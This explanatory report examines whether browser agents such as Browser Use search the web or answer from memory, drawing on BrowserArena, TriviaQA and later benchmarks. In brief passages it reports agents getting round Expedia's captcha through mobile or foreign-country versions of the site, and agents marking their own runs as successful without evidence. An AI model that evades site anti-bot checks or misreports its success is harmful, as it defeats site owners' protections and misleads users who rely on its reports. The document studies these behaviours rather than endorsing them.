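# Whether web agents answer factual questions by searching or from memory, and what this shows about their reliability

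## How a web agent can answer a factual question

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser or a search tool and chooses its own actions step by step. When someone asks it a factual question, it can run a search, open a site whose address it has memorized, or answer immediately from what it learned in training. The answer may read the same in all three cases, but how far a reader should trust it depends partly on where it came from. Researchers have therefore begun to count how often different agents search and to test what makes them search.

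### Models, harnesses and traces

A language model takes in text and outputs text. Training adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training text well, which also stores many facts in those parameters. Parametric knowledge, or memory, is the information a model can produce from training alone, without looking anything up. It is limited to what the training text contained, and a model can produce equally fluent text about something it never learned. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives these limits as the reason researchers began connecting models to search engines and browsers.

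On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, gives the usual formula for an agent, which is agent = model + harness. The harness is the software and instructions around the model. It calls the model, carries out the actions the model specifies, returns the results to the model and controls when the process stops. Some developers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the running loop, but here "harness" covers both because either can make an agent more or less likely to search. Two products with the same model can behave quite differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

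A trace is the record of one run. It contains the agent's actions in order, the pages that came back, and any goals or reasoning the model wrote down.

### The loop

One example is Browser Use, an open-source library that lets a model control a real browser. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the version used in that study worked on the live web. At each step the model receives the task, its previous steps, the current address, the open tabs and a numbered list of the elements on the page. A model that accepts images also gets a screenshot with the numbers drawn on it. The model replies with a judgement on whether the last goal succeeded, a note of what it has done so far, the next goal, and one or more actions. The library calls the note "memory", but it only records the current run and is separate from the model's parametric knowledge. Browser Use then performs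 the actions and sends the model the new state. According to the AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry, no person has to approve any of the steps.

That version had 24 actions. Most of them are things a person does with a mouse or keyboard, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, switching tabs and picking from a menu. Answering a factual question mainly takes four of them, whose names and form have since changed.

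| What it does | Version in *BrowserArena* | Later 0.x versions | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a query to a search engine | Search Google | search | search helper, off by default |
| Opens a given address | Go to URL | navigate | goto_url |
| Has a language model pull out what the goal asks for from the page | Extract Page Content | extract | no built-in action; the model writes its own code |
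| Ends the run | Complete Task | done | finish |

The names in the third column come from Browser Use's *Available Tools*. Version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026, dropped the fixed list, and the model now writes Python code with browser helpers, according to Browser Use's documentation. Zunic (2026), in *browser-use 1.0.8*, explains that the search helper is off unless the developer turns it on and that each search costs money. An agent without the helper can still open a search engine's page, but its list of tools gives it no cue to do so. A default like this could change whether an agent searches or answers from memory without any change in what its model knows.

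Xu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RAVine*, a framework for testing search agents, write the same loop as three equations:

$$(\tau_t, p_t) = M(q, H_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = \tau_t(p_t), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(\tau_t, p_t, o_t)\}$$

Here $M$ is the model, $q$ the question and $H_{t-1}$ the history up to the previous step. At step $t$ the model picks a tool $\tau_t$ and its parameters $p_t$, such as a query or an address. The tool returns a result $o_t$, and all three go into the history. When the model stops calling tools, it writes the answer. The same $M$ that chose the queries writes the answer, and it can still draw on everything in its parameters. The history therefore shows which results the model could have used, but not whether it used them or answered from memory.

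### One question, three routes

Many tests of search and memory use trivia questions, often from TriviaQA. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions with answers, gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions without a particular document in mind, and the researchers looked for evidence afterwards. They searched Bing for each question, removed trivia sites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address, and downloaded the top ten remaining results. They added Wikipedia articles on the people and things named in the question, then discarded every document that lacked the answer, which left about six documents per question. They also offer an unfiltered set of 110,000 questions for systems that must find their own documents.

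The dataset suits web agents in some ways. Its answers are short, and about 93% of them are titles of Wikipedia articles, so there is often an obvious page to open. But the questions have been public since 2017, and a current model has had many chances to learn the answers in training. The dataset therefore tests what agents do when they could often answer without the web, and is a poor guide to how they handle questions about very recent news.

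One question asks for the 1961 commando film that drew on the Dodecanese Campaign, a failed Allied attempt to capture a group of Aegean islands in the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*.

An agent can search for the answer. Its first action is Search Google, with a query such as "Dodecanese Campaign 1961 film", which returns a page of results. If a snippet names the film, the agent can finish there. Otherwise it clicks a result, extracts the relevant passage and calls Complete Task with the title. An agent can also search by opening Google's home page and typing the query into the box. Its first action is then Go to URL, so anyone sorting traces has to check more than the action's name.

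**Direct navigation.** The agent skips the search engine and guesses the address of a Wikipedia article, which is easy because Wikipedia builds its addresses from article titles. For example, it may open the article on the Dodecanese campaign, extract the passage about the film and finish. It needs memory only to know where to look, and can still get the film's title from the page. Direct navigation also includes runs where the agent opens the article on *The Guns of Navarone* instead, though it could hardly have picked that address without already knowing the answer.

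Sources disagree about whether this route is a fault. Anupam and colleagues list it among the ways agents fail, because the site an agent jumps to may be harder to navigate than one it would have found by searching. Xu and colleagues cite opening a page before any search as an example of inappropriate tool choice. Anthropic, however, advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody planned for. For a question about a well-documented wartime campaign, a search would probably add little.

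In a **direct answer**, the agent calls Complete Task as its first action and gives the film's title as the result. The harness allows this; in the later 0.x versions, Browser Use describes the finishing action as always available. The trace has one step and contains no evidence.

When Anupam and colleagues put 100 TriviaQA questions to five browsing agents, these were the routes they looked for.

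### Route, source and correctness

The route is how an agent reached its answer, as shown by its actions, and anyone with the trace can see it. The source is where the answer's content came from, which may be a retrieved page, the model's parameters, or a mixture. Correctness is whether the answer is true. We cannot safely assume that an agent that searched got its answer from the web, or that an answer from the web is probably right.

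If an agent's first query is "Guns of Navarone Dodecanese Campaign", the title is in the query before any page has loaded. The agent searched, but the model supplied the answer and the web could at most confirm it. Such a search has some value, since a page might have contradicted the model, but the confirmation can be weak. Joshi and colleagues use this question as an example. A sentence that introduces *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film directed by J. Lee Thompson contains the right title but doesn't mention the campaign. They found that a document containing the answer actually answers the question a little over 75% of the time, so a check that looks only for the answer text would also accept the rest.

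A stricter standard is that a claim must be grounded, meaning that the content of a retrieved page supports it. Anthropic recommends groundedness checks for research agents. These checks are useful because readers can then verify the claim against the page. They do not show whether the claim came from the page or from memory, since the model could have made the same claim without the page.

An agent can also search and then ignore the result. For example, the results page might list the right film, but the agent answers *Where Eagles Dare*, presumably from memory. Its trace would show a sensible search and a good page, followed by a wrong answer. An agent might also answer correctly by ignoring a page that lists the wrong film. Xu and colleagues object to models writing from internal knowledge after a search, whether or not the claim is true, because nobody can attribute it to a page.

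Finally, one agent answers *The Guns of Navarone* in one step. The answer is correct, but the trace contains no evidence for it. A lucky guess would leave the same trace, and a wrong answer would leave one that differs only in the title. Complete Task includes a marker for success or failure, but the model sets that marker itself. Anthropic makes a similar point that an agent's announcement of a flight booking counts as a success only if the reservation exists in the database.

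Judging correctness therefore requires a standard from outside the run, which for TriviaQA is the answer key. Joshi and colleagues score an answer by exact match and by how many words it shares with the key, and they accept Wikipedia's alternative names for the same thing. When they reviewed 100 answers from an early system that had been marked wrong, they found that the key was mistaken for 3 and lacked a valid answer for 3 more. Another 12 answers were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". A far stronger model makes fewer real mistakes, so flaws like these would probably account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

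### Searching too much, too little, and knowing which

Search overuse means searching when the model could have answered from memory, and search underuse means answering from memory when it needed to search. Anthropic, which had to tune this balance for its own chatbot, gives the weather as an example of something a model should look up and the founder of Apple as something it should simply answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) argues against searching every time because it is slow and expensive, and brings in noisy pages for no benefit. This argument is strongest when the user only wants the answer. If the user also wants to check it, a search the model didn't need may still have found a useful page.

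*SAAS* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of search overuse. A search is unnecessary if the model already knew the answer, and redundant if the agent already had enough evidence from earlier searches. For the Navarone question, a search is unnecessary if the agent already remembers the title, and redundant if a page it found earlier has linked the film to the campaign.

*Search Wisely* (2025) counts a search step as overuse if the model could have reached the same answer from its own knowledge and the earlier steps. The researchers test this by making the model answer the step again without searching and comparing the two answers. They don't check whether the answers are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times still counts as having overused search. *Search Wisely* counts a step as underuse if the model doesn't search and the step leads to a wrong answer. *MetaRAG* (2026)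 defines underuse more narrowly, excluding cases where the agent already had the right evidence and misread it. Neither definition counts a correct guess made without searching as underuse. Because definitions differ, figures for overuse and underuse from different papers may not measure the same thing.

Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly without tools. It is the simplest estimate of how many answers could have come from memory, but it is measured over a set of questions and cannot show whether the model relied on memory in any single run.

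Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence for each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them will be correct. Calibration matters to the choice between searching and answering from memory, because an agent has to decide whether to make its first search before it has seen any evidence. An agent that is confident in a wrong answer has no apparent reason to search.

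## What five browsing agents did with 100 trivia questions

BrowserArena, which Anupam and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, is mainly a website where people submit a browsing task, see how two agents handle it and vote for the better one. In a small additional experiment, the researchers gave 100 TriviaQA questions to each of five models running in Browser Use: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o4-mini. They then read the traces and labelled by hand how each run approached the question.

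| Model | Used the search action | Typed into google.com | Opened Wikipedia | Direct answer | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 4 | 74 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| R1 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns both show searches. Anupam and colleagues call the first "Google API", but in Browser Use's code from that period, the search action loads Google's results page in the browser. Llama 4 reached Google without that action in about a quarter of its runs, although using it would have saved a step or two.

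Leaving out the failures, 438 runs have a route, and 428 of those are Google searches. All ten exceptions belong to o4-mini.

### How much 100 questions can show

o4-mini gave only nine direct answers in 100 questions, so its true rate is uncertain. The exact binomial 95% interval is 4.2% to 16.4%, or from about one TriviaQA question in 24 to about one in six.

The zeros are uncertain too. If a model answers directly with probability $p$ on each question, the chance of seeing no direct answers in 100 questions is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound:

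$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.030$$

Claude 3.7, R1 and Llama 4 could therefore each skip the web on up to about 3% of such questions without this experiment revealing it. The two-sided method used for o4-mini gives a slightly higher limit of 3.6%.

The gap between o4-mini and the others is probably real. Every model got the same questions, so we can compare two models question by question. o4-mini answered nine directly and R1 none. If both were equally inclined to answer directly, each of those nine differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all nine going the same way would be $2/2^9$, or about 0.4%. The cause is less clear. Reasoning before acting can't fully explain the gap, because R1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also do that.

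This arithmetic accounts only for chance variation in one set of runs. It doesn't show how the same models would behave with another prompt, another harness or harder questions.

The failed runs are a bigger problem than the sample size. Half of Gemini's runs failed, as did 12 of o4-mini's, and Anupam and colleagues don't explain why. In the worst case, all of these runs would have been direct answers, bringing the totals to 50 for Gemini and 21 for o4-mini. If we discard the failures instead, Gemini has no direct answers in 50 runs, which only puts an upper bound of about 5.8% on its rate of answering directly.

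One possible cause is that Browser Use requires every reply to be in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. *Chapter 2*, part of a machine-written tutorial on the library's code, explains that the harness cannot act on a reply in ordinary prose because it cannot tell which action to take. Such problems were common in BrowserArena's main study, where "repeated parsing errors" described about a quarter of the examples of user feedback. A run that failed this way before its first action would have no route to label. Exactly 50 failures in 100 could also come from an outage or a usage limit partway through the batch, and the main study did lose some responses to system outages.

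### Does a search mean that the model didn't know?

Anupam and colleagues sort the runs into two scenarios. In one, the agent recognizes the question and either answers it or opens the relevant Wikipedia page. In the other, it lacks the knowledge and searches Google first. Both scenarios are defined partly by whether the model could have answered from memory, but the trace shows only the route the agent took.

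The larger models probably knew many of the answers and searched anyway. A literal reading would mean that Claude 3.7 and R1 recognized none of 100 questions from a dataset that has been public since 2017. It would also mean that the only model to recognize any was o4-mini, which recognized ten even though it is small and probably has the least room for trivia in its parameters.

Measuring closed-book accuracy on the same 100 questions would have tested this by showing how often a model searched for questions it could already answer. Asking each question several times would be better still. Searching is mostly unnecessary if a model gives the right title in ten out of ten attempts, but worthwhile if it does so in only six.

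Song, Thai and colleagues (2025) did measure this baseline for a different set of questions in *BEARCUBS*. Their benchmark has 111 questions whose answers must not appear in Google's snippets or top-ranked results when someone searches for the question's own words. Without tools, GPT-4o got 2.7% of them right. R1, one of the models in the trivia experiment, got 8.1%, and the researchers concluded from its correct answers that it was mainly guessing. If an agent searches on questions like these, that is decent evidence that it needed to. The same inference fails on TriviaQA if R1 already knows most of the answers.

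The baseline also depends on the model. In *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model with 7 billion parameters that answered without retrieval averaged about 14% by exact match over six question sets. A model that weak usually needs to search. None of this can be carried over to the five models in BrowserArena, which is why their missing baseline matters.

A direct answer also doesn't prove that the agent knew the answer. o4-mini may have been confidently wrong on some of the nine questions it answered directly. TriviaQA comes with an answer key, but Anupam and colleagues report no accuracy for any route. Even a perfect score on nine questions would be weak evidence of reliability, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of such answers would start at about 66%.

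### What the prompt told the models

Anupam and colleagues conclude that agents generally "follow the instruction" and use Google as their main source. It isn't clear what instruction they mean. They print the prompts they used to generate and judge the tasks in two other tests, but not the prompt the agents received with the trivia questions.

The Browser Use harness sends a default set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before anything else. This default changed during 2025. The version from the first half of the year specifies the same four-part reply that BrowserArena's agents gave, while a longer version from around the middle of the year adds a separate block of reasoning. The study probably used the earlier version or something close to it.

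That earlier prompt does not tell the model to use Google, and it mentions a new search only as something to try when the agent is stuck. For tasks that involve finding information, it tells the model to call the extraction action on specific pages, and its example opens an address and extracts the content. A model that copied the example would navigate directly to a page. The search action's description says that queries should be concrete and not too long, but it does not specify when to search.

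The prompt also doesn't forbid answering from memory. It instructs the model to finish as soon as the task is complete. If the model can already name a novel's author, answering in one step could be a reasonable way to follow that instruction. The longer prompt doesn't generally require a search first, although it does instruct the model to mark a run as unsuccessful if any part of the result is uncertain.

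Other developers write the kind of instruction that Anupam and colleagues seem to have in mind. For example, the prompt of one open-source browsing agent states that the model usually starts research by going to google.com and searching. If the BrowserArena team added a similar line, that alone would explain most of the results in the table.

If they didn't, the models may have been responding to the general setting. The default prompt introduces the model as an agent for automating browser tasks, and nearly everything after that concerns pages, tabs and buttons. A model given a trivia question after that prompt might well assume that the user wants it looked up. This would produce hundreds of searches whether or not the models knew the answers. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with one extra sentence telling the agent to answer from memory when it is sure.

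In its prompting guide, Browser Use advises users to name actions in the task. One example tells the agent to use the search action to find Python tutorials. A user who cares how the agent gets an answer can therefore specify the method, so a count of the methods agents use partly measures how users word their tasks.

A harness can also determine an agent's first step without any instruction. In the system built by Yu and colleagues, every run starts on an offline copy of Wikipedia with content up to 2022. The agent's twelve actions include clicking, typing, opening an address and stopping with an answer, but not querying a search engine. If agents had only that copy to browse, a table like BrowserArena's would have empty Google columns for every model. Worse, a run that looked up an unfamiliar fact would be counted in the Wikipedia column, which Anupam and colleagues treat as a sign that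 the agent recognized the question.

### Why direct navigation counted as a failure

The researchers ran the trivia experiment because direct navigation was one of the failure modes they had identified in their main study. In that study, 98 people submitted the 109 tasks that the researchers kept. Participants also marked each of the agents' steps as correct or incorrect for its stated goal and explained what had gone wrong.

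Anupam and colleagues turned this feedback into categories automatically. Each of their 218 examples paired an agent's goals with a person's feedback. GPT-4o proposed four short descriptions for each example, 872 in all, and a clustering program grouped the similar ones. GPT-4o then judged which descriptions applied to which examples. The researchers kept the descriptions that best helped a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, predict the original text.

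With ten clusters, one category was "direct URL navigation attempts", which matched 77 of the 218 examples (35.3%). The paper describes these examples as step-level labels. However, 218 is exactly twice 109, and two agents attempted each task, so each example may well cover a whole run.

The 35.3% measures how often GPT-4o thought an example involved going directly to an address, not how often doing so caused trouble. The same list of "failure modes" contains "cookie consent success" and "goal completion without failures", which matched 31.2% of examples, so the method evidently found descriptions that fitted the data, including some of things going well. When the researchers ran the method with five or fifteen clusters, neither run produced a category with the same name as the 35.3% one, though the run with fifteen had one for "URL error references".

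They call this a failure because an agent may lose time on a site that is hard to navigate. That is plausible for the tasks in the main study, such as finding the last train of the day on a particular ticket website. But even in those tasks, the user has named the site, and most people would open it directly.

Trivia questions are an odd way to test for this problem. The instructions to participants ruled out tasks that a chatbot could answer alone or that Google's results page would settle, and gave naming the members of the Beatles as one example of an unsuitable task. The researchers then tested the resulting failure mode on questions of almost exactly that type. Wikipedia articles are also about as easy to navigate as web pages get. The experiment helps show whether agents search for well-known facts, but it provides little evidence about the delay that made direct navigation look like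 a fault.

The Wikipedia column doesn't record which article o4-mini opened, so we can't tell whether it remembered only where to look or already knew the answer. The first scenario also groups the visit with direct answers, which hides that the model had at least some evidence in front of it.

A model that finds the right evidence may still not use it. One question in Song and colleagues' benchmark asks how a particular encyclopedia of ancient languages transcribes a letter of the Lycian alphabet. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator found a copy of the book, left the page immediately and turned to a different website for its answer. The answer was wrong, and it didn't match that website either. Someone who checked only whether Operator had reached the right source would have counted this run as a success.

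### Guessed addresses

An agent that navigates directly to a page has to produce the address itself, either by recalling one it saw many times in training or by assembling one from a familiar pattern. The trace looks the same in both cases unless a guess fails. A missing page does little harm, since the agent sees the error and can run a search. A guess that opens a real page about the wrong person or event is more dangerous, because the agent may take a plausible answer from it and stop.

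BrowserArena has more evidence about this from another test, in which Anupam and colleagues gave the same five models 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia. The site reliably blocked the agents with a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, and the researchers recorded what the agents did to get around it. The percentages below overlap because one run could include several strategies.

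| Strategy on the Expedia tasks | Claude 3.7 | R1 | Llama 4 | Gemini 2.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a link that might lead to the right page | 61% | 82% | 70% | 25% | 98% |
| Searched Google for another link | 77% | 95% | 61% | 43% | 100% |
| Tried the mobile version of the site | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Tried Expedia's site for another country | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 29% |

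R1 never went straight to a web address on the trivia questions, but it did so in 82% of the Expedia tasks. Unlike the trivia questions, every one of these tasks contained the words "on Expedia", so the agent knew which site to use, and the captcha gave it a reason to try other addresses. The zeros in the trivia table therefore cannot mean that a model is unable or generally unwilling to go straight to an address.

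The last two rows probably show the behavior closest to guessing. An agent can try a mobile version or another country's site by altering an address it knows and hoping that the new one exists. o4-mini did this far more than the others, and it was also the only model to skip Google on any of the trivia questions. It may be generally inclined to act on what it remembers, but two experiments are weak evidence for that.

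One weakness of these percentages is that the researchers used o4-mini to read the traces and mark which of 14 strategies appeared, so it was judging its own runs as well as the other agents'. The researchers also don't report how many of the addresses were wrong, which would be the most useful number for anyone worried about invented addresses. It should be fairly easy to get by recording every address the agent opened that had not appeared on an earlier page or in the task, then checking whether it loaded and was the intended page.

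Some developers try to prevent guesses with a rule. *Gemini in Chrome*, an unofficial copy of the prompt for Google's browser assistant, forbids guessing, constructing or modifying addresses. The assistant may give the user only links that came from an open tab or a tool's output. The prompt uses Google's own home page as an example of an address the model might know from memory. The rule applies to links in the assistant's reply, where an invented address would reach the user unchecked, whereas an agent that opens a guessed address finds out what is there.

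### Newer models and newer harnesses

Developers have since replaced all five models with much stronger ones, so the percentages in the trivia table shouldn't be applied to browser agents in late 2026. Newer models may know more of the answers, but we can't infer from that which way the counts would move. If the large models of 2025 were searching for things they already knew, extra knowledge alone might change very little.

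The harness has changed as well. Zunic's current package page offers a command-line version of Browser Use that a user can add to a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The coding agent has its own instructions and may have its own search tool. It could search with that tool first and open the browser only to read a page it had found. In the browser's record, this would look like direct navigation, even though the address came from a search engine.

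Anyone repeating the experiment would therefore need the trace of the whole system, which commercial products don't always provide. When Song and colleagues tested five of them in early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 DeepSearch showed an average of about 70 steps per question and Convergence AI's Proxy about six. OpenAI's Deep Research listed only the top-level addresses of the sites it had visited, so a reader could see that it had visited Wikipedia but not which article it had opened.

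## Experiments on when models choose to search

The BrowserArena counts show whether each agent searched or answered from memory, but not whether it needed to search. An experiment can test this by mixing questions that every model can answer from memory with questions about facts too recent for any of them to have learned. A model that chooses well should search only for the recent facts.

### Textbook facts and two days of news

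Nipun Pathirage and Kwan Srijomkwan built such a test from 400 multiple-choice questions for *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, published in October 2026. Half the questions are about widely known facts, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms (the Arms Trade Treaty). The other half are about specific facts from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed came after the models' training data. One of these asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in India's capital on 18 November (gold).

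GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of questions from the same pool of articles. It wrote each news question around one fact from an article. For each known question, it was given only a theme of one or two words, so the answer could not depend on the article. Every question has a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

The researchers gave the questions to GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Small and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without its vendor's own search tool. With the tool, a model could search, answer from memory or decline. Unlike the agents in BrowserArena, it did not control a browser, so it could not navigate directly to a website.

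The runs without search provide the closed-book baseline that BrowserArena lacked. All five models got between 98.5% and 99.5% of the known questions right, so searching on one of these is almost certainly unnecessary. It is less clear whether the news questions need a search. Without search, the models declined to answer between 43% and 77% of them, but got 69% to 79% of the rest right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The gold question, for example, mentions a price that is typical of gold, so a model that answers a question like this without searching may be making a sensible guess.

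### Scoring a decision to search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan score the news questions with a Net Awareness Score (NAS) and the known questions with a Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS):

$$\text{NAS} = \frac{\text{aware} - \text{unaware}}{\text{news questions}}, \qquad \text{KIS} = \frac{\text{confident and correct} - \text{wasteful}}{\text{known questions}}$$

Both run from −1 to 1. When search is available, each response earns the following points before averaging.

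| Response | News question (NAS) | Known question (KIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, then answered correctly | +1 | −1 |
| Searched, then answered wrongly or declined | 0 | −1 |
| Answered correctly without searching, with a sound reason | 0 | +1 |
| Answered correctly without searching, with an unsound reason | −1 | 0 |
| Answered wrongly without searching | −1 | 0 |
| Declined without searching | −1 | −1 |

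On the gold question, a model that searches and picks gold earns a point. If it searches and picks silver, it gets zero, since the error may have come from the search engine. If it declines without searching, it loses a point, because it had a tool that might have found the answer. On the Arms Trade Treaty question, a model that answers immediately and explains why earns a point, while one that looks the treaty up first loses a point even if its answer is right.

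Neither score means much alone. A model that always searched could do well on NAS but would get −1 on KIS, and one that never searched could have an excellent KIS.

Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges whether a reason is sound by comparing it with a stored explanation. Nobody checked its verdicts against human ones, and they have a large effect on KIS. GPT-5 mini, Grok and Mistral score between 0.76 and 0.80 with the judge and between 0.97 and 0.99 without it. Almost all of their apparent shortfall on known questions therefore comes from how the judge rates very short explanations, so the plain search rates are easier to interpret than KIS.

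### What the products did

| Product | Searched on news questions | Searched on known questions | News questions right, with search available | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 83% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% (unverified) | 11% (unverified) | 26% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | 42% | −0.51 | 0.80 |
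| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not measured | not measured | 59% | not usable | not usable |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only two of the 200 known questions. In BrowserArena, Claude 3.7 and R1 searched on all 100 trivia questions. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ, but it fits the suspicion that the browsing harness, rather than gaps in the models' knowledge, prompted many of the BrowserArena searches.

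Mistral Small, by contrast, searched on 39 of the 191 news questions with a valid result and got 38 of those right. Of the 152 it didn't look up, it answered 42 correctly and 20 wrongly, and it chose "not enough information" for the other 90 even though it had a search tool.

Mistral may have recognized that it lacked the answer but failed to act on this. A general habit of declining is a less likely explanation, because it declined almost none of the known questions in the runs without search. It could still have been reacting to surface features of news questions without estimating its own knowledge.

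NAS is a reasonable measure of whether a model uses its search tool, but a poor measure of how often the model will mislead people, because it penalizes declining as heavily as answering wrongly. A wrong answer can mislead someone, while a refusal usually just wastes their time. Mistral's NAS of −0.51 therefore makes it look worse than many users would find it. Without the reasoning judge, Mistral's NAS is −0.38, and that figure would rise to about 0.09 if declining without a search counted as zero.

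GPT-5 mini and Grok also declined about 12% of the news questions after searching. Some of those questions had no answer that a search could find, so declining was right. Other models may try to answer such questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improves accuracy on answerable questions but makes models worse at declining unanswerable ones.

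### Time cues as triggers

Many of the news questions are easy to recognize from their wording. Of the 200, 117 contain a time cue such as "2025", "November" or "recent", compared with only one of the known questions. A model could therefore do fairly well by searching whenever a question contained such a cue, without assessing whether it could answer from memory.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan checked this by splitting the news questions into those with a time cue and those without. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions with a cue and 82% of the rest, and Grok searched on 99% and 77%. Both models' NAS was about 0.84 on questions with a cue and just under 0.6 on the rest. Mistral searched on 34% of the questions with a cue and 2% of the rest, and 37 of its 39 searches were on questions with a cue.

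Wording therefore seems to be part of what triggers a search, and for Mistral it may be most of it. It can't fully explain the results for GPT-5 mini and Grok, which still searched on about four in five of the news questions without a time cue, compared with one in a hundred known questions. They may have been reacting to other features, such as an unfamiliar name or an oddly precise number, or had some usable estimate of their own knowledge. This experiment can't separate those possibilities.

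The split also compares different questions, and those with dates may differ from the rest in other ways. A stronger test would use each question both with and without the date. It would also add "recent" to questions about textbook facts, to see whether the word alone can cause an unnecessary search.

The prompt was meant to tell every model to search only for "current, real-time information" or obscure facts it didn't know, so a model that searched when it saw a date could also have been following this instruction. But the instruction can't be the only reason for the effect, because a coding error left it out of GPT-5 mini's prompt, and that model was still more likely to search when a question had a time cue.

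Another approach keeps the wording the same and changes only the facts. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of book titles and asked when each book came out. Some of the books were from 2014 to 2019 and others were from 2026, after the models' training cut-offs, but nothing in the request revealed which were new. The researchers built similar sets about GDP growth, the ages of Nobel laureates and product launches, and tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models. Without tools, average accuracy was 53% on the older facts and 1% on the newer ones, so the newer facts nearly always required a search.

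In one condition, a coordinating model could answer each item directly or pass it to a copy of itself that had web search. It answered 21% of the items from memory and got some of them wrong. For example, gpt-oss-120b said the book *The Room on Rue Amélie* was published in 2021, when the correct year was 2018. It found the right year when the researchers required it to delegate the question.

A correct decision to search didn't always lead to a useful search. One coordinator assumed that *The Calamity Club*, a new book, was a film and asked its copy for the film's release year. Mistakes like this help explain why requiring models to delegate didn't prevent wrong answers. On GDP figures for 2025, GPT-5 was 89% accurate when it searched for itself, 43% when it could choose whether to delegate and 35% when it had to delegate.

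### Faults in the measurements

Most of what we know about the faults in the news experiment comes from Pathirage and Srijomkwan's audit of their own code. The worst fault is that their program recorded a search by Gemini whenever Google's response contained at least one candidate answer, which it always did. The program therefore recorded a search for all 400 questions, and Gemini's KIS was exactly −1. The experiment doesn't show how often Gemini actually searched, although the score alone would suggest that it searched every time.

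The flag for whether Claude searched is also doubtful. It was on when a response had more than one block of content, and the researchers had not kept the raw responses needed to verify it. According to the flag, Claude searched on 124 news questions and then declined to answer 79 of them. In 31 of those, its explanation referred to a "future" or "fictional" date, which is strange if it had just read search results about that date. Perhaps the results never reached the step that wrote the final answer, or perhaps Claude hadn't searched. The flags for GPT-5 mini, Grok and Mistral looked plausible, but they were checked only by reading the code.

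The models also received different prompts. GPT-5 mini got none of the shared instructions, and Grok got an irrelevant extra sentence about extracting invoice data. Mistral's prompt included the sentence discouraging searches, which could explain part of the gap between Mistral and GPT-5 mini. Grok's prompt also discouraged searches, but Grok searched on 90% of the news questions, so the sentence doesn't suppress searching in every model.

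Some of the answer keys are wrong. One question relies on a statement that the second season of the television series *Landman* premiered on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", but that date was a Tuesday. Another asks when Monster Beverage's share price reached its highest point in the past year, and its answer was only sure to be right on the day the article was published. A few questions refer to "the article" without identifying it. No person reviewed the full set.

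These errors affect accuracy and NAS more than the search rates, which don't depend on the answer key. They can't explain why two products searched on about 90% of the questions in one set and 1% in the other. The exact percentages are less certain because each product was tested on each question only once per condition.

### Judging that a tool is needed and using it

Mistral's 90 refusals suggest that a model can recognize a gap in its knowledge without acting on it. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with KAware, a benchmark of 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 need external tools throughout, 398 need none and 368 need them for only part of the work. The researchers tested 18 models, counting the thinking and non-thinking versions of some models separately.

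Some KAware tasks require tools, for example to check live data, send an email or read a private database. Others, such as translation and summarizing, need no tool. KAware can therefore show whether models use tools selectively, but because its tasks aren't trivia questions, we can't use its percentages to estimate how often a web agent will search for a fact.

Each model faced the tasks in two ways. In the judging test, it saw the task and a list of tools, and marked each tool as essential or unnecessary without attempting the task. In the acting test, it received the task with the tools available and decided for itself what to call. Li and colleagues compared both sets of tools with the set the task required, using Jaccard similarity:

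$$J(X,T) = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of required tools and $X$ is the set the model named or used. The measure divides the number of tools the two sets share by the number that appear in either. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and today's weather there. The task requires one tool, a weather service. A model that calls only that service scores 1. If it also calls an encyclopedia to look up the capital, it scores 0.5, because the sets share one tool out of two. If it calls only the encyclopedia, it scores 0.

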